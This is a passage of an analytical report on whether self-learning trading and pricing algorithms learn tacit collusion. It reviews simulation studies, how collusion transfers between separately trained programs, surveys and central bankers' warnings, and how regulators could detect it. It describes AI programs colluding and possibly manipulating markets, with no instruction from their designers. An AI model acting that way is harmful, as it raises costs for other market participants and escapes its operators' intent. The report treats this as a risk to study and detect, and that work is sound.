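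### Training in a simulated market

Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their programs in simulated markets before letting them trade. This answers much of the objection, because a firm can simulate billions of periods without losing money and turn exploration off before the program places a real order.

Training in a simulator also creates a new difficulty, because the simulator has to include rivals. In the trading experiments, the two traders learn together, and the experimenters then measure how they behave with each other. Two competing firms would train their programs separately, each using copies of its own program or guesses about its competitors as the simulated rivals. The two trained programs would trade against each other for the first time in the live market.

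Eschenbaum and colleagues tested what happens at that first meeting, using the pricing game from the original experiment by Calvano and co-authors. Two Q-learners chose from 20 prices and saw both prices from the previous round. Exploration faded about 80 times as fast as in the trading game. Training ended once neither learner's choices had changed for 100,000 rounds, which happened in over 99% of runs.

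The three economists trained many pairs of programs, then matched programs from different pairs against each other. In some tests, the market was the same as in training, and the runs differed only in their random starting points. In others, they also changed the market's parameters. They froze the programs' strategies and measured the collusion index again.

Collusion consistently disappeared when the programs met new partners. They mostly set prices at the competitive level, because they had fitted their strategies to the partner they trained with. Longer play with frozen strategies did not bring the high prices back. If the programs kept updating, they could learn to collude again, but this took so many rounds that Eschenbaum and colleagues thought it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

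The result changed when the economists gave each program only its own last price and not its rival's. Collusion could then survive the move to a new partner in some of the markets. The programs had less to memorize, so they learned simpler patterns that did not depend on one partner's behavior.

A frozen program that sees only its own last price cannot react when a rival undercuts it, so the collusion that survived cannot have depended on punishing the rival. It is more like the restraint of over-pruned traders than a price trigger, and a rival that looked for its best reply could probably exploit it.

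Eschenbaum and colleagues concluded that the main danger may arise when firms design their programs, before the programs interact. Firms that coordinated on design, for example by adopting the same restrictions, could make collusion robust even if they then trained their programs separately. The economists add that collusion looks very likely wherever learning in the market itself is feasible and cheap.

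### Which kind of trading collusion would transfer

Nobody has published the same test for informed traders, but the two mechanisms should respond to it differently.

Price triggers look fragile. Suppose one pair of traders learned in training to order 0.27 each, so that the price usually closed 54% of the gap between the average and true values. Another pair learned to order 0.30 each, which usually closed 60%. If a trader from the first pair meets one from the second in a live market, their orders close 57% of the gap, which differs from what either was used to in training.

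1. For the trader from the more cautious pair, this looks like cheating. The excess is equivalent to a burst of noise about 11% of the size of its own order, and bursts of 2.5% were enough to set off punishment in Dou and colleagues' tests. It therefore orders 0.33 in the next period.
2. The price now closes 63% of the gap, which is too much for the other trader as well, so it also turns aggressive.
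3. If both later return to their usual orders, the price closes 57% of the gap again and the cycle restarts.

The two traders could spend much of their time competing, even though each had learned to collude with its old partner. Punishment could still work if the traders' triggers for punishment allowed for differences of this size, or if separate training runs ended with nearly the same orders. An easy way to test this would be to swap partners between Dou and colleagues' finished sessions.

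Informed traders also have an advantage over the sellers because they see a single price instead of their rival's exact action, and the pricing experiments suggest that learners with less information overfit less to one partner. But the trigger for punishment depends on that price, so hiding it would remove the punishment along with the overfitting.

Over-pruned traders would carry their restraint into the market more easily, because it does not depend on what the rival does. If a trader that has learned to order 0.27 meets one that has learned to order 0.30, they earn 0.116 and 0.129 respectively, both more than under competition. Against a rival that competes, however, the first trader would earn less than if it had competed too.

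Training in a simulator therefore solves the learning-time problem for both mechanisms, but it creates a matching problem for price triggers. It also lets firms find and correct over-pruning.

The way a firm chooses among its training runs could instead make collusion more likely. Suppose it trains 1,000 pairs of copies and keeps the program from the most profitable pair. Mutual restraint raises profits within a pair, so this procedure favors cautious programs even if nobody at the firm intends to collude. If a competitor used the same procedure, two cautious programs could end up trading against each other. A firm that tested each program against a range of independently trained rivals would be less likely to choose a cautious one.

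### Faster learners

Q-learning with a table is an inefficient way to learn. The neural networks in Lillo and Macrì's selling game trained on 5,000 sales, or 50,000 decisions in total. The shortest learning time in Dou and colleagues' simulations was 400 times as long.

Even so, 5,000 sales could be a lot for a real firm. If it made one comparable sale a day, training would take about 20 years. At 100 a day it would take 50 trading days, provided a rival was selling the same stock during each one. Faster algorithms need fewer attempts, but a firm may still have few opportunities to make them.

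Lillo and Macrì's trained programs kept most of their restraint when the noise changed, whereas Eschenbaum and colleagues' programs lost theirs when they were paired with new partners. The two results are compatible because Lillo and Macrì kept each program with the partner it had trained with. Keppo and colleagues paired a trained Q-learner with a language model, and no pair converged. This limited evidence suggests that an unfamiliar rival is a bigger obstacle to collusion than a change in noise.

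Language models may avoid long learning times, since pairs of patient models in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game settled on prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without joint training. If firms use language models to trade, the slowness of Q-learning is largely irrelevant, but evidence that Q-learners collude in a trading market would not apply to those models either.

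### What the known systems decide

Whether these results apply to live markets depends on what firms let their programs decide. Dou and colleagues cite three signs that self-learning trading is spreading: an order type on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning, trading bots on major digital platforms, and the growing use of AI by leading hedge funds and trading firms. Reinforcement learning is the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning.

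The best-documented example is Nasdaq's Dynamic Midpoint Extended Life Order, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2023, but its learning system has little in common with an informed trader. The trader who uses the order still chooses the stock, whether to buy or sell, and the number of shares. The learning system sets how many milliseconds the order must wait before it can trade at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. A longer wait gives more protection against trading just before the price moves, but makes a trade less likely.

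Nasdaq runs this system for everyone who uses the order type. The system has no position of its own and does not compete for profit with another learner. Its approval shows that a regulator will accept reinforcement learning inside a large stock market, but not that a trading firm would let such a program decide how much to buy.

The other two examples could involve programs that choose positions, but neither shows that they do. "AI" at a hedge fund can mean software that reads company reports or forecasts prices, while a person or a fixed rule decides how to use the forecast. Such a model learns from past data and doesn't need to place random orders. It also doesn't learn how rivals respond to its own trades.

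The term "trading algorithm" covers systems that differ greatly in how closely they resemble the simulations.

| System | What it decides | Closest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's order type | How long an order waits | None |
| Execution program | How to split up a trade that someone else has chosen | Lillo and Macrì's selling game |
| Market-making program | The prices at which it will buy and sell | The dealers of Colliard and colleagues |
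| Position-choosing program | Whether to buy or sell, and how much | Dou and colleagues' trading game |

Dou and colleagues themselves describe the recent growth as adoption "in trade execution". Evidence that firms use learning in execution programs supports Lillo and Macrì's game better than the trading game, because an execution program has to complete its order and can choose only when to trade, whereas an informed trader can collude by not trading fully on its news.

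### What surveys and officials report

Recent surveys show that AI has spread quickly through finance but rarely acts alone. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarizes a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the two surveys differed in their respondents and questions.

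A smaller group of 105 firms answered the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. They used them mostly to support decisions that people made and executed. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

These figures are only indirect evidence about trading because they cover financial services as a whole and count an AI agent that answers customers the same as one that trades. An agent can also be autonomous without learning from its own profits, and a self-learning execution program may have very little autonomy. The survey makes it unlikely that autonomous AI traders are common among the firms that took part, but it does not count Q-learners or similar programs.

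Officials who discuss trading directly say something similar. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking forum that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* gives research as an example of such a task. Breeden also cited a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, but that figure, too, covers every kind of use.

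In the October survey, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated as highly material. This matters more for collusion than the number of agents, because competing traders who bought their programs from the same supplier would share a design without talking to each other. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion could survive under a similar condition. The survey does not show how many of these systems trade, or how often direct competitors use the same one.

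Jonathan Hall returned to the subject in a speech that the Bank published on 11 November 2026. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall said that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Legal 500 describes the speech as an argument about delegation, built on three case studies. Hall sees AI agents as a new version of the old problem of handing decisions to an agent whose goals may differ from one's own. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulation.

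Hall's warning is about what could happen. A year earlier, he told a committee of British MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He also said the Bank was monitoring whether the technology was growing as it expected. His warning is consistent with this earlier assessment, because collusion among a few traders could raise costs for others without endangering the financial system.

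Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning the same month. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he named collusion and market manipulation among the dangers of using AI in financial markets, and said self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize those markets. Neither the reports of these speeches nor the academic studies discussed so far identify a deployed trading program that learned to collude.

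### What data could reveal it

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because the data outsiders usually see could not reveal one. Public trade records show prices and quantities but not which firm placed each order or what it knew. High profits would not prove collusion either, since Banerjee and Malikov showed that uncertainty about noise can make competitors earn as much as a cartel.

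Exchanges hold better data. Aldridge describes how Aquilina and co-authors studied races between fast traders using message-level data from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed orders that ordinary trade data leave out. If such records also identified each firm, investigators could look for a price trigger in a live market. They would need occasions when the price moved for reasons other than news, such as a fund selling shares to repay its investors. If the suspected firms then traded more aggressively on later news, but only after large moves of this kind, their behavior would match the simulations.

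An ordinary trader might react the same way for other reasons, for example because it expected the fund to keep selling. Knowing when firms adopted learning programs would help separate these explanations. Researchers could follow the study of German petrol stations and test whether informed traders held back more after the second of two rivals had adopted a learner, and whether the change grew gradually as the programs gained experience. A sudden change on the day of adoption would suggest that the designers had built in the restraint.

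The strongest evidence would come from the programs themselves. A regulator with saved versions of two rivals' programs, their training records and the data they received could run copies in a simulated market. Comparing early and late versions would show whether the restraint came from training. The regulator could also apply the tests discussed earlier: forcing one copy to cheat, replacing the last price with a meaningless number, and searching for a more profitable order against the frozen rival.

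The regulator could also use the records of each program's information to calculate the competitive and cartel benchmarks, which is nearly impossible from prices alone.

Firms may not hold all of this material. According to Legal 500, 81% of respondents to the UK survey relied on vendor assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems. It also reports that controls on data risks before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. A regulator investigating two firms with the same supplier might have to get the training records from the supplier. It would also need the firms' own logs, because a program that keeps learning after deployment changes from the version the supplier delivered.
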